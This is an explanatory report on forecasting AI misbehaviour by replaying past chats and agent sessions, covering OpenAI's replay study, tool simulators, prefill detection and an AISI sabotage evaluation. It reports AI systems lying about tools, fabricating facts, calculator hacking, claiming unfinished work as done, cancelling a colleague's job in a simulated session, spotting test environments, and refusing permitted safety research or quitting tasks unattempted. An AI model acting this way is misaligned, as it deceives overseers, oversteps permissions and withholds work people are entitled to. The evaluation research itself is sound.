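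Incident files are the most selective of these records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with outside investigators, including Redwood Research. Such files can help an evaluator reconstruct how a failure developed and build a task that re-creates it.

Outsiders rarely see these internal records. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026). Without such access, researchers mostly have to study coding agents through public projects.

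### What can researchers learn from public coding projects?

*AgentLogs* (2026) is the largest of the public collections. It contains 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. The logs include the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Nearly all the sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, so the data mostly reflect how that agent behaves and how the people who choose it work.

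*SWE-chat* (2026) is smaller, with almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. It records developers who run agents from their own command lines and keep giving them instructions, with an average of about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. In *AgentLogs*, by contrast, agents take on tasks and submit the results as proposed changes to the code, with an average of about 45 tool calls per session. *SWE-chat* may therefore be a better source for studying how an agent responds to corrections, but only about 6,600 of its sessions include reasoning.

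Developers have to opt in to *SWE-chat*, which warns that early adopters may not resemble other users. *AgentLogs* adds that the sample leans towards successful outcomes, because developers have to install a logging tool and then commit its records (save them in the project's history). Someone who abandons a hopeless session may never commit the records.

Other collections have similar problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat* with 14,789 that developers had exported using SpecStory and left in GitHub projects. CodeSpeak's *Donate AI Coding Sessions* asks developers to send in their histories directly and uploads nothing without their explicit action. Donors could therefore easily leave out embarrassing or confidential work, which may include the sessions that matter most for safety.

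Some records show the result of an agent's work but not the session that produced it. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from five coding agents. For 33,596 of them, it also includes comments, reviews and related issues. These show how people responded to the agent's work, which a session log may not. But without the session log, a researcher can't tell whether the agent took a dangerous shortcut to reach a harmless-looking result.

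Even the best of these collections are a limited substitute for an AI company's own records. Public projects contain plenty of ordinary engineering, but they rarely involve training a frontier model or managing the cluster it runs on.

### What does a replay need that a reader doesn't?

A grader needs a session's messages and actions in order, with enough detail to judge the fault in question. For example, a grader can't tell whether a model lied about a tool without seeing what the tool returned. Williams and colleagues use the category "fabricated facts" for cases where a model presents something as true after indicating in its chain of thought that it isn't. A grader can't identify these cases without the chain of thought, even if the rest of the record is complete.

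Replay requires all the information the candidate model needs to continue the work. For a simple chat, this means the exact text of the prefix, the model's standing instructions, and the settings that would apply in real use.

Evaluating a model on agent work requires much more extensive records. Suppose an agent running on the old model has spent 60 steps looking for the cause of a crash, and the evaluator wants the candidate model to take over at step 61. If the candidate opens a file that the old model never opened, the evaluator needs a snapshot of the repository to supply the file's contents. The snapshot has to match the repository as it was at step 61, including the old model's edits and any uncommitted files.

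If the candidate runs a test, the evaluator may be able to run that test on an isolated copy of the code. But the repository doesn't show which jobs are running on the cluster, so if the candidate requests a list of them, the tool simulator has to produce a plausible one, using the responses in the original session and logs of similar calls from other sessions. The evaluator also needs a record of the original agent's permissions to judge how serious an attempted action was.

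Removing private details can make a record unusable for replay even when it is still easy to read. If every server name has been blanked out, for example, an agent can't connect to the servers. For the public agent logs, researchers can often recover the published code from a project's history, but not the uncommitted files or the outside services that the agent used.

An evaluator can avoid most of these requirements by asking a model only what it would do next. Anthropic did this with real research sessions from January to March 2026. Its researchers found 129 moments where the person working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models only the work before that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposed step was better than the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51%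 of these comparisons and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

This takes much less work than a full replay because nobody has to carry out the proposed step. But it measures judgement about research and can't show what the model would do with real permissions. The result also depended heavily on which moments Anthropic chose. In a separate set of 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

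## How well does replaying past conversations predict a new model's behaviour?

For ordinary chat, replaying old conversations gives a rough but useful forecast of how often a new model will misbehave. In the ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, and the worst by a factor of 21. Replay usually predicted correctly whether a fault would become much more or much less common, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

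### The five steps

The method has five steps, illustrated by the researchers' forecast for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.2.

First, the evaluator draws prefixes at random from recent conversations with the old model. Every eligible user turn has the same chance of selection, so longer conversations are more likely to be sampled.

Second, the candidate model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. Williams and colleagues write this as X → Y, where X is the model that writes the replies and Y is the model whose users supplied the prefixes. For a fault c, the share of replayed replies that show the fault, r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the share in real use once X is deployed. For hateful content, r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) was 25.1 per 100,000 turns, and r_c(GPT-5.4) was 39.0.

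Third, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misalignment that nobody is tracking. Fourth, the evaluator adds any new kinds to the list, chooses a grader for each kind and records the expected rates. The graders' instructions have to stay the same from then on, because a developer who could reword them after release could make almost any forecast look more accurate.

Fifth, the evaluator runs the same graders on real conversations after release. The evaluator can then check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. If a grader makes the same mistake equally often before and after release, a forecast can closely match the later measurement while both are wrong about how often the model misbehaves.

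### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came only from the "Thinking" versions, which write a chain of thought before answering. The researchers left Codex sessions out of this part of the study, in addition to the traffic removed by the filters described earlier.

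Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

Four releases allow three forecasts, each using the previous model's conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their predictions, meaning that they filed them, along with the tests they would apply, before looking at the outcome. They had three hypotheses:

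1. Replay would forecast rates more accurately than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.
2. Replay would forecast rates more accurately than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of hard prompts.
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at or above about 3 per 100,000 turns.

The team filed the first version on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the replay more realistic, and they filed revised forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome. But these forecasts came after the release, so they could not have informed the decision to release the model.

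After seeing the real rates, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made replay look worse by comparison. The researchers published the results from every stage.

### Did replay predict the direction of change?

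The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 comparisons described earlier. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives these results as 92% and 54%, which makes them seem more reliable than a sample of 13 justifies.

Three of replay's five extra successes were the extremism cases, where the hard prompts never predicted a change, and the other two concerned violent wrongdoing. Without the extremism cases, replay got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7, a difference that could easily be luck. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release where the researchers made their forecasts blind. Replay got all four right, and the hard prompts got two.

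Replay got only one large change wrong. It predicted that the rate of sexual content from GPT-5.2 would fall by a third, but the rate rose by two thirds. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts were right in 9, so neither was much use. Small changes are harder to distinguish from noise and usually matter less.

Before a release, though, a developer knows only which changes replay predicts will be large. In the published figures, replay predicted that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of these, and by at least that much in 7. In the two that moved the wrong way, replay had predicted that GPT-5.2 would improve. One of these was violent wrongdoing, where replay predicted that the rate would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter.

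### Is replay better than reusing the old rates?

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting the direction of change. The direction forecasts compared two replays, one with each model, so a bias that affected both equally cancelled out. The same bias would distort a forecast of the rate itself. The table shows ten of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, real use | Replay off by a factor of | "No change" off by a factor of |
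|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
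| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Factors like these are misleading when a count is zero. If a replay of 100,000 turns contains no cases of some fault and 100,000 real turns contain three, dividing three by zero would make the forecast infinitely wrong, even though the difference is small. Williams and colleagues therefore use Jeffreys smoothing, which calculates every rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N is the number of turns.

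In the example, the forecast becomes 0.5/100,001, or about 0.5 per 100,000, and the real rate becomes about 3.5 per 100,000, so the forecast is off by a factor of 7. With 300 cases, the extra half would make almost no difference. For the counts in the example, a common alternative formula, (K + 1)/(N + 2), would give a factor of 4 instead of 7. So a large factor for a very rare fault may reflect only a handful of cases and the choice of formula.

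Over all 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation between the predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2 to 4 counts as much as going from 200 to 400. Much of this correlation arises because some faults are far more common than others. In real use, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any sensible forecast would show a gap that large. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods.

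For the preregistered tests, the researchers used a different measure of accuracy, the negative log-likelihood, which gives a worse score the more surprising the real count is under the forecast. If the forecast gives each turn a probability p of containing the fault, and the fault appears in K of N turns, the score per turn is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and a forecast equal to the real rate gets the best possible score. Zeros would cause the most trouble here, because a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score if the fault appeared even once.

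The researchers then averaged the difference between two methods' scores across the categories. The p-value is the probability of an average difference at least this favourable to replay if neither method were really better.

| Comparison | First forecasts (6 March) | Revised forecasts (20 April) | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay against "no change" | p = 0.64 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.66 |
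| Replay against Challenging Prompts | p = 0.13 | p = 0.006 | p = 0.047 |

The first hypothesis therefore failed. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of "no change". A few common faults largely determined this result, because errors on common faults affect the score much more than errors on rare ones. For example, being off by a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts worsened replay's score more than being off by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking. Replay did much better than "no change" on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These two differences almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap. Because the result depended so heavily on a few categories, one copying error could move the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

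Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed most. It beat a forecast of "no change" for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the other 9. Part of this pattern follows from how they divided the categories. A no-change forecast is by definition off by at least 1.5 times in the first group and by less in the second, so it would do badly in the first and well in the second whatever method it was compared with.

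A better argument for replay is that it can be used to warn developers of a change in behaviour, which a forecast of no change never can. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly.

The second hypothesis did somewhat better. Replay was more accurate than the Challenging Prompts estimates for 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers calculated this by trying every combination of plus and minus signs on the nine differences in score. Of the 512 combinations, 24 favour replay at least as much as the real one does. But the researchers had seen the outcomes before they corrected the Challenging Prompts estimates, so they don't treat this as a confirmed prediction. The result didn't reach the threshold with the forecasts they originally filed.

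### Calculator hacking

The study's most encouraging result and its worst forecast both concerned calculator hacking, the browser misuse that GPT-5.1 introduced. The researchers found the fault when they later simulated GPT-5.1's deployment and ran their automated audit on the replies. If OpenAI had done this before the release, it would have known about the problem. OpenAI notes that a replay can reveal such a fault even when the original conversations contain no example of it, because the new model produces it in response to ordinary prefixes.

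This is limited evidence that the audit works, because it covers only one fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about. The third hypothesis depends on the same kind of audit, which found no new kind of misalignment in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers assumed that the audit would catch any new kind with at least ten examples in the sample. A fault with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 turns would appear about 20 times in 700,000 turns, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers allowed for up to ten new kinds of fault, which brings the total chance of missing at least one to 5%. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the assumption about the audit, which the study tested only on calculator hacking.

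After calculator hacking was added to the list, replay greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it. GPT-5.2 had done it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7, so a developer would have thought the fault was nearly gone. The rate more than tripled, to 35.2. In 700,000 turns, that is about 250 cases, compared with a prediction of about 12.

A replay can therefore reveal a fault but still predict its frequency poorly. A few examples are enough to reveal a fault, but estimating its rate accurately requires the replay to trigger it about as often as real use does. OpenAI accepts that occasional errors of this size make the whole method less trustworthy for release decisions. If a replay predicts a sharp rise in some fault, the developer can't be sure whether the new model is worse or the prediction is wrong.

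### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could separate these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gave them three comparisons for each fault:

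- r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4) against r_c(GPT-5.4). The model and the conversations are the same, so any gap beyond sampling noise comes from the environment.
- r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) against r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4). The model and the environment are the same, so the gap comes from the prefixes.
- r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) against r_c(GPT-5.4). This is the full error of the forecast.

If each gap is a ratio, the first two multiply to give the third, so they can partly cancel. For example, if a faulty environment halves the rate of a fault and the older prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the real rate. This looks fairly accurate only because two larger errors partly offset each other.

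For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the worst errors. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So changed prefixes can explain a factor of at most about 2.5 of the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment.

The researchers suspect that the main problem was generating the replayed replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. They don't identify what suppressed calculator hacking, but it consists of misusing a browser, so it will depend on how the replay handles browsing. A comment under the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues describes another difference between replays and real use. Real tools sometimes return errors, and files sometimes change after the model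 has looked at them. These surprises can lead a model to reason about whether it is in a test, and the commenter suggests that they are less common in a replay without simulated tools.

Privacy protection can also distort the replay. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before using them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that replay showed an increase in fabricated facts, but that removing these details may have led the grader to flag fabrication where there was none. OpenAI also thinks the removal may have affected results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to different degrees. If so, comparing the two models' replays would not cancel the bias.

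OpenAI considers it good news that the environment caused the largest errors, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some evidence that they have improved it. The company had GPT-5.5 replay its own past conversations and compared the results with real use. The median error was a factor of only 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where they could be noise. However, these figures cover forbidden content, not dishonesty such as calculator hacking. The median was also never the main problem, and a lower one doesn't guarantee that the worst errors have gone.

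### One reply at a time

Replay generates only one reply to each prefix, so it doesn't show how a whole conversation with the new model would have gone. Suppose the old model answers a question about a lease as if the user were the tenant, and the user replies that they are the landlord. The new model receives both the mistake and the correction. In real use, it might have answered correctly the first time, or made a different mistake and received a different correction.

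Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. The comparison of prefixes also suggests that simulating only one turn had a limited effect on accuracy. When GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's, the rate of a fault changed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That difference includes the effect of another model having written the earlier replies and any change in what people were asking about. But the two models are closely related, and conversations with a very different successor might take a very different course.

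The simplification may matter more for faults that could build up over time, such as encouraging emotional dependence. Replay predicted a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 for that fault, when the real rate was 32.1. This was one of its worst forecasts, though the published figures don't show that the missing turns were to blame. OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance, self-harm and mental health problems by having a simulated user hold a long conversation with the model, because some problems may only emerge over many exchanges. These simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the results can't replace a forecast of ordinary rates.

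### When people's use changes

A forecast from old conversations assumes people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Williams and colleagues list several things that could change this, including world events, seasonal habits, new tools, and privacy rules that alter which conversations OpenAI may reuse. Their sample of GPT-5.2's conversations ended on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March.

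The researchers deliberately drew their prefixes from a long period, which covers more situations and makes the sample less sensitive to one unusual week. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better, because rates varied so much within each model's deployment. However, the largest shifts were bigger between models than within a deployment. This is somewhat encouraging, because replay is supposed to predict the shifts between models.

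Recent conversations would not help much if a new model could do something its predecessor couldn't. For example, if OpenAI gave ChatGPT permission to send emails for the first time, the old conversations would contain no requests to send one. The study covered four successive releases of one product over about seven months, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that replay would still predict behaviour after a sudden change in what a model can do.

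### What happened in later releases?

OpenAI has used replay in several launches, and its system cards show how the method has changed. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included forecasts as a pilot, mainly to check that nothing had become much worse. It predicted that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not violate the harassment policy, which means 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The later study used a more realistic replay and revised the forecast to 36.5, but the measured rate was 63.4. The revision therefore made the harassment forecast less accurate, although it improved replay's average score.

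In April 2026, OpenAI described the method as "still experimental" and acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. In July, it stopped relying on the replayed rate alone when reporting results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of that release. It instead compared r_c(GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-5.5) with r_c(GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.5), so that a bias affecting both replays would cancel.

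This adjustment can help, but not always. For harassment in GPT-5.4, it would have raised the forecast from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, it would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to about 8, further from the actual rate of 11.4.

On this basis, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden content about as often as GPT-5.5 overall. The two statistically significant changes were a 40% increase in forbidden sexual content and a roughly 40% decrease in harmful replies about mental health. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories at once. With ten categories, an average of one would show a significant change by chance.

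The July report also shows how easily these forecasts can become impossible to check. OpenAI had changed its replay and measurement software so much since April that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates. In April, it estimated a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from the change in measurement. OpenAI says it will prioritise making this check possible for future system cards. It could keep a copy of the old graders and run them on a sample of real conversations after release.

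The forecasts, graders and real rates behind all these results come from OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the test with public conversations from WildChat, and calculator hacking reappeared in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. This is evidence that the fault doesn't depend on one private set of prefixes. But the replication wasn't independent, because both researchers also worked on the original study and checked their results against OpenAI's figures. An independent test would need another company to publish forecasts for its own models and then measure the real rates, preferably for a release that differs more from its predecessor than these did.

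## Can a long research session with tools be replayed or rebuilt?

An agent's session is much harder to replay than a chat because many of the files, services and running jobs it depended on will have changed. OpenAI's tool simulator gets around this well enough that another model could not tell the resulting sessions from real ones. It is less certain whether a candidate model misbehaves as often in these sessions as it would in real work. Researchers can also rebuild a session from its opening request. Sessions rebuilt this way have so far looked less realistic, but they give researchers more control.

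### Standing in for the tools

According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation. An evaluator can rarely restore all of those things to their original state, and letting an untested candidate model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the evaluation is supposed to predict.

If a tool simulator had only the candidate's request to go on, it would have to guess most of the details of its response, so Williams and colleagues gave theirs four aids:

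- The original trajectory. If the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the simulator can return the recorded response, and it can adapt that response for a similar call. The record also preserves things that went wrong at the time, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. The researchers think this may be important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.
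- The codebase at the matching commit, meaning the saved version of the code that the old model was working on, along with any files that nobody had yet added to the project's history. The code sits in a container, an isolated environment for running programs. If a command needs no network or outside system, the simulator can run it there and return the real output.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions. The simulator can search it to see what a tool's output normally looks like.
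- Read-only access to network services. The simulator can look something up without changing it, though it will see the service as it is now, which may not match the day of the session.

### A session that leaves the recorded path

Suppose a researcher ran forty evaluation jobs overnight and three produced no results. The researcher asked the old model to recover the missing results and update a summary table. The old model listed the files in the results folder, found an out-of-memory error in the log of one failed job, resubmitted all three jobs with more memory and updated the table. An evaluator now gives the candidate model the same request, with everything before it unchanged.

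| What the candidate does | What the old model did | How the simulator can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the results folder | The same | Return the recorded list of 37 files |
| Reads the log of a different failed job | Read one log | Adapt the recorded log |
| Runs the tests for the scoring script | Never ran them | Run them in the container and return the output |
| Lists all jobs on the shared cluster | Never looked | Write a list in the format of similar responses in the database |
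| Cancels a colleague's job to free some memory | Nothing similar | Decide whether the cluster would have allowed it |
| Lists the jobs again | Nothing similar | Repeat the earlier list without the cancelled job |

The container and the recorded responses make the first three steps fairly reliable. From the fourth step on, the simulator largely makes up the situation. Read-only access to the cluster wouldn't help much, because it would show today's jobs instead of the ones running that night.

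The candidate cancelled a colleague's job without asking, which a grader should record as a serious fault, and no real job was lost. But the simulator made up both the colleague's job and the memory shortage that gave the candidate a reason to cancel it. To estimate how common this fault is, the evaluator needs the simulator to produce crowded clusters about as often as they occur in real life.

The simulator's response also affects what the candidate does next. If the real cluster would have rejected the cancellation, the candidate might have given up, asked the researcher, or looked for a way around the rejection. If the simulator reports success instead, evaluators can't see which of these the candidate would have done.

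### Could a judge tell the difference?

Williams and colleagues tested their simulator on the roughly 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI's own staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared prefix, followed in random order by the real final turn and the candidate's version with simulated tools. The judge had to pick the real one.

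Without the four aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Each aid the researchers tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately improved the simulator's instructions and the judge's, so the simulator was tested against a stronger judge as the rounds went on. However, OpenAI left out sessions that lacked the full state of the code, and those would presumably be harder to simulate.

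Even a score this close to 50% doesn't show that the candidate would behave the same way in real work. Suppose a system refuses the agent permission to do something in 1% of real sessions, the simulator never produces such a refusal, and the sessions are otherwise indistinguishable. A perfect judge would recognise the real session whenever it contained a refusal and would have to guess in the other 99% of cases, so it would pick the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time (0.99 × 50%).

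OpenAI reported that same score. Its simulator may not have had this flaw, but the score can't rule it out. If agents mostly misbehave when something blocks them, a simulator that leaves out 1% of sessions could leave out most of the misbehaviour.

The judge was based on the same model as the simulator, so it may have overlooked mistakes that this model typically makes. It also could only read finished sessions, whereas a candidate can test its surroundings, for example by saving a file and checking that it is still there ten steps later.

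Williams and colleagues also checked behaviour more directly by having GPT-5.4 replay its own staff sessions with simulated tools. Each kind of misalignment was about as common as in the real sessions. This is better evidence than the realism score because developers want to know the misalignment rate. But replaying a model's own sessions was probably the easiest case for the simulator, since the model will often make the same calls again and the recorded responses will often fit. A new model is more likely to do something that the old one never tried.

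The researchers then forecast how often GPT-5.5 would show each kind of misalignment in staff work, but they did not report how those forecasts compared with its later behaviour. In chat, the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, an error found only by comparing the forecast with real use. OpenAI says its method can also support risk assessments before internal deployment. For agents, the evidence for this so far is a realism score and one same-model check, both from OpenAI.

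### When simulated responses contradict each other

A simulator can give two answers that are each plausible but can't both be true. In the invented session, the cancelled job might reappear in the second list, or a colleague's job might go from one hour of running time to three.

Mixing real and simulated tools creates more chances for this. Suppose the candidate asks to download a dataset. The simulator blocks network access and writes a message saying that the download has finished. The candidate then runs a script, which really executes in the container and can't find the file. To prevent this, the simulator would have to create a suitable file as well as the message, with contents that make sense when the script reads them.

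Small error rates matter in long sessions. If each simulated response had an independent 0.5% chance of visibly contradicting an earlier one, a session with 200 of them would have a 63% chance of containing at least one contradiction. The final turn of a session may have far fewer simulated responses, but companies increasingly want to know about long ones. OpenAI says the persistence of its long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

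A contradiction can distort the result in two ways. The candidate may infer that its environment is artificial, which OpenAI expects to happen more often as models get better at detecting such flaws. Even if it doesn't, it may treat the contradiction as a real problem. For example, it might spend 20 steps looking for a file that the simulator had reported as downloaded. The evaluation would then measure how the candidate handles a broken system instead of the behavior it was meant to test.

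### Turns that the candidate didn't write

In a replay, the earlier turns come from the old model, but the candidate receives them as though it had written them itself. Researchers call text inserted this way a prefill. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can tell prefills from their own output.

The researchers began with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered consistently across seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. They measured what they call resistance by checking whether the model returned to its usual choice, and detection by asking it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted.

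Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where the researchers inserted them. It never flagged its own text as inserted. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

Detecting an insertion and resisting it often did not go together. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier turn, the closest of the three to a replay, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice without identifying the insertion in 28% of trials. In another 4%, it identified the insertion but went along with it anyway. An evaluator who only searches for remarks about altered text would therefore miss many cases where the candidate did not follow the old model's turns.

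The results for more realistic transcripts are harder to interpret. When the earlier turns described seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that they weren't its own. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts in which Opus 4.5 really had behaved that badly, so they couldn't check whether it would have said the same about those.

Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own turns from those of other models in coding sessions with many tool calls, but did little better than chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this apparent skill came from superficial cues, such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them substantially changed the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had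 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test, in which 14 models saw the same conversations with some turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.80, which means it would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

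This is fairly reassuring for replay, where the candidate has to continue the session but isn't asked who wrote the earlier turns. It isn't conclusive, because a model can change course without saying why. OpenAI's main checks on realism would not have detected this effect either, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in the comparison of evaluation awareness, as was GPT-5.4 in the check with simulated tools. The earlier turns therefore matched each model's own style and habits, which would not be true for a new model before release.

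For chat, the effect is probably modest, since the older prefixes changed GPT-5.4's fault rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The effect could be larger in agent sessions, because the candidate may inherit dozens of decisions it would not have made. An evaluator could avoid this by starting the replay at the researcher's first message, before the old model acted. The candidate would then have no turns from another model to recognise, but it would have to do the whole task. The recorded tool responses would match its actions less and less as it went on, so the evaluator would more or less be re-creating the task.

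### An invented job at an AI company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took re-creation further by inventing the jobs as well. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers tested whether any would sabotage safety research given the chance.

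The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model tests another by playing the user and writing the tool responses. Without constraints, the testing model could invent suspiciously convenient tools or give obviously fake responses. To prevent this, the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and built an imitation of Claude Code with similar standing instructions and a fixed set of tools.

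Each scenario combined a research goal with an activity. For example, a model might have to write training data that would make another model less inclined to preserve itself, or choose a monitor for live traffic. The researchers varied whether the work would change the assistant itself or a different model, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the sessions, but every flagged session in the subset the researchers read was a false alarm. The models had usually given reasonable explanations for choices that were not the best available. This is some evidence that the models don't sabotage such work readily. The researchers acknowledge that it is much weaker evidence about a model that would do so only when it was confident of escaping notice.

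Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, for instance on the grounds that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. The goal of the research affected refusals most. Whether the work would change the assistant itself made no overall difference, which the researchers could establish because they controlled every part of the scenario.

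Models occasionally refused to help with the researchers' own work too. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format the descriptions of these scenarios, saying it didn't want to assist research involving deception. It also refused to edit transcripts so that models would claim to be in real use, until a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important. The early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that the simulation had reproduced a real tendency.

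Some of the behaviour may have come from the simulation itself. Models working alone had a tool for announcing that they had finished, and Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. If a model stopped without using the tool, it received an automatic message to continue, and sometimes complied after two or three such messages. In a real company the assistant might have had a colleague to consult, so it is hard to know whether it would have behaved the same way.

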